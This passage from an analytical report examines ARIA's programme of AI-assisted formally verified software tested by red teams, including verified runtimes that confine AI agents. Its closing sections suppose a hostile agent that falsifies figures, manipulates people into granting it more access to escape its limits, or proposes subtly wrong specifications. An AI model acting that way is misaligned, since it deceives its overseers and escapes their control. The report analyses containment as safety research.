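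The argument applies to what ARIA calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to a program and making it behave in a way its designers did not intend. If the program is proven to do only what its specification allows, an attacker has no such behaviour to exploit. ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or read physical signals from a machine. It cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of all cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

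### The helicopter that hackers could not break into

ARIA hopes to do faster what the US agency DARPA has already done. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) built formally verified control software for real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that expert red teams, which attack a system as an enemy would, could not break the software. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, co-wrote an account of the programme.

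The seL4 microkernel was one of the components that withstood the attacks. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. If the microkernel works correctly, an attacker who takes over a camera program cannot use it to reach the flight controls unless the designers have connected the two.

HACMS is stronger evidence than a benchmark score because skilled people tried to refute the claim on working machines. But the proofs covered software, not the physics of flight, so HACMS did not produce the provably harmless drone that Andrew Dickson asked for.

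The labor the proofs required kept the method from spreading. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or one to two lines per person per working day. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Ammann concedes that formal methods have remained a specialist's tool.

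The Signal proofs show that AI has greatly reduced this cost, but Google DeepMind produced them with its own system and expert reviewers. ARIA's trials should show whether much smaller teams can repeatedly get useful results from AI on different kinds of software.

### How a trial works

ARIA offered £20 million for three to six building teams, called blue teams, and one red team. Each blue team would receive about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. ARIA expected most of this to pay for two to four people and for computing, at up to £200,000 per cycle on average. The red team would receive £2 million to £3 million and had to be independent of the blue teams.

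In its application, a blue team names the component it wants to secure first and gives a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what they can do. The team lists the exact properties it will prove and every assumption the proof will make. It also states whether the proof will cover the source code or the machine code that the processor runs, because a compiler can add a flaw absent from the source code. Four of ARIA's six example targets show how these choices limit a claim.

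| Component | Attacker | What the proof would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server for SSH, a common way to log in to remote machines | Anyone who can send data to the server | Malformed messages cannot corrupt memory, and nobody gets in without a valid login | Errors in the cryptographic routines or the operating system |
| Control software for a private network | Someone who tampers with its traffic or takes over one legitimate device | Devices can find and reach only what the access policy permits, even after keys change | Flaws in the encrypted connections, or mistakes in issuing identities |
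| A chain of checks on an AI system's output | Possibly the AI system itself | Every message or action passes through all the checks before release | Whether the checks recognize harm |
| A runtime, the software environment in which AI agents work | An agent that somebody has hijacked | The agent can use only the files, tools and connections it has permission to use | Harm the agent can do with those permissions |

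Each cycle starts with six weeks of building and proving. The red team can watch this work throughout, so it does not have to spend the seventh week learning how the system works. It spends that week attacking the system, then reports what it tried, what happened and how to reproduce any successful break. In the eighth week, the builders study the report and agree on their next target with ARIA. The targets are supposed to become more ambitious as AI improves.

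ARIA looked for projects on components that many other systems depend on, with precise claims, strong teams and a credible route to real use. It wanted most of the work done in the UK. Projects had to use AI to do what human effort alone could not. ARIA said it did not want projects that made vague or inflated claims of assurance, or that only built tools. The rule against inflated claims is welcome in a field where critics have objected even to the word "guarantee".

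### What counts as failure

The call has no pass mark for a component. ARIA lists nine considerations, including the precision of the specification, the realism of the threat model, the results of the attacks and the chance that anyone will adopt the product. A component could do badly on one and well on the others, and ARIA does not state how much each one counts.

The significance of a successful attack would depend on how the attackers got in. If a malformed message corrupted the memory of the verified SSH server, that would contradict the theorem, so there would have to be an error in the proof checker or in the formal description of the program. If the attackers exploited a bug in the cryptographic routines, the theorem would still be true, but one of its assumptions would be wrong. If they logged in with a stolen password, nothing the team promised would have failed, but the owner would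 still have a compromised server.

ARIA treats every one of these breaks as something to learn from before the next cycle, rather than deciding in advance which would refute a team's claim. This makes sense for engineers, but it means a team could suffer a break in every cycle without ARIA ever having to conclude that the method had failed.

If the red team fails to break a component in a week, that is only moderate evidence that the component is secure. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a component has an exploitable gap, and the red team would find such a gap half the time, the chance of a gap after a week with no finding is still 25 per cent. ARIA also planned for the red team to handle three to five blue teams in the same week, so it would be working on several components at once.

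Outsiders will be able to do some checking themselves, because blue teams must publish all their specifications and proofs. The teams keep ownership of the software, but if a team takes no steps to deploy or sell it within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. ARIA has not promised to publish the red team's reports, although it wants them to be clear enough to serve as "a credible external record". Without those reports, outsiders could not count how many components the attackers broke.

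The trials also lack a baseline, because ARIA no longer asks for the forecast of general AI progress that the cancelled call of June 2025 required. If the teams verify much larger components in late 2027 than in 2026, it will be hard to tell how much of the gain came from the programme.

### The trials in December 2026

By mid-October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, according to its programme page. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Eight awards of £2.5 million each would use the whole £20 million, leaving nothing for a red team, so ARIA must have added money, made some smaller awards or counted the red team among the eight. In early December, ARIA still promised on its funding page to announce successful applicants "in the coming months", but that line appears to be out of date.

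The call remains open. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists another application round that closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA had warned that it might make no awards in any given round.

ARIA planned to start the first cycle on 1 September. On that timetable, the first attack week began on 13 October and the second will begin on 8 December. One round of attacks on new components would provide little evidence of whether the method works at scale. ARIA plans a workshop after three cycles, which would fall in February 2027 or soon after. The programme ends in November 2027, so there is time for at most eight cycles.

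### Whether this is a test of safe AI

The trials do well on two of the report's five questions. The milestones have dates only weeks apart, and people outside the building team try to prove each claim wrong. The red team is less independent of ARIA than of the builders, because ARIA pays it, takes its advice on the programme and makes the final judgement. A bigger weakness is that the trials have no failure condition, so ARIA can meet every date without putting its hypothesis at risk.

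The frontier model is mainly a tool in these trials. Success would show that AI has made formal verification affordable for important programs, but not that anyone can write a trustworthy model of a power grid or a human body.

Ammann thinks the work still matters for AI safety, partly because she expects working systems with guarantees to change what AI safety researchers and regulators believe is possible. ARIA also wants to protect the computers that run AI models from theft and tampering. As with the earlier argument about laboratory security, though, that benefit does not depend on whether guaranteed-safe AI works.

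The runtime for AI agents is more relevant to the central claim. Its designers assume that the agent may be hostile, just as the water tank proof allowed for a hostile controller. If an agent is allowed to read one folder and send messages to one address, the theorem would show that it cannot open another folder or contact anyone else through the runtime, however clever it is. At least one of the eight funded projects is about containing agents, so before the end of 2027 ARIA could have a verified limit on what a frontier model can do, and results from attempts to break that limit.

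Such a limit would still not cover much of what people fear. The agent could put false figures in a permitted message, or persuade the person who reads it to grant more access. ARIA excludes manipulating people from pure cyber, but a capable AI trying to escape its limits would have good reason to manipulate them. A proof about the chain of output checks has a similar gap, because it shows that every answer reaches the checks, not that the checks will recognize instructions for making a pathogen. The world model and safety specification were supposed to describe harm, and that hard work still has not been done.

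So Zac Hatfield-Dodds's doubt about whether software security is an AI safety agenda still applies to most of the trials. Projects that confine AI agents are a partial exception, because they restrict the AI itself.

Ammann also acknowledges that the programme depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI agents are. One open question she lists is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker cannot make a hostile model work hard or stop it from suggesting a subtly wrong specification. The teams are using AI because they have too few people to do all this work, and those few people also have to catch the AI's mistakes.
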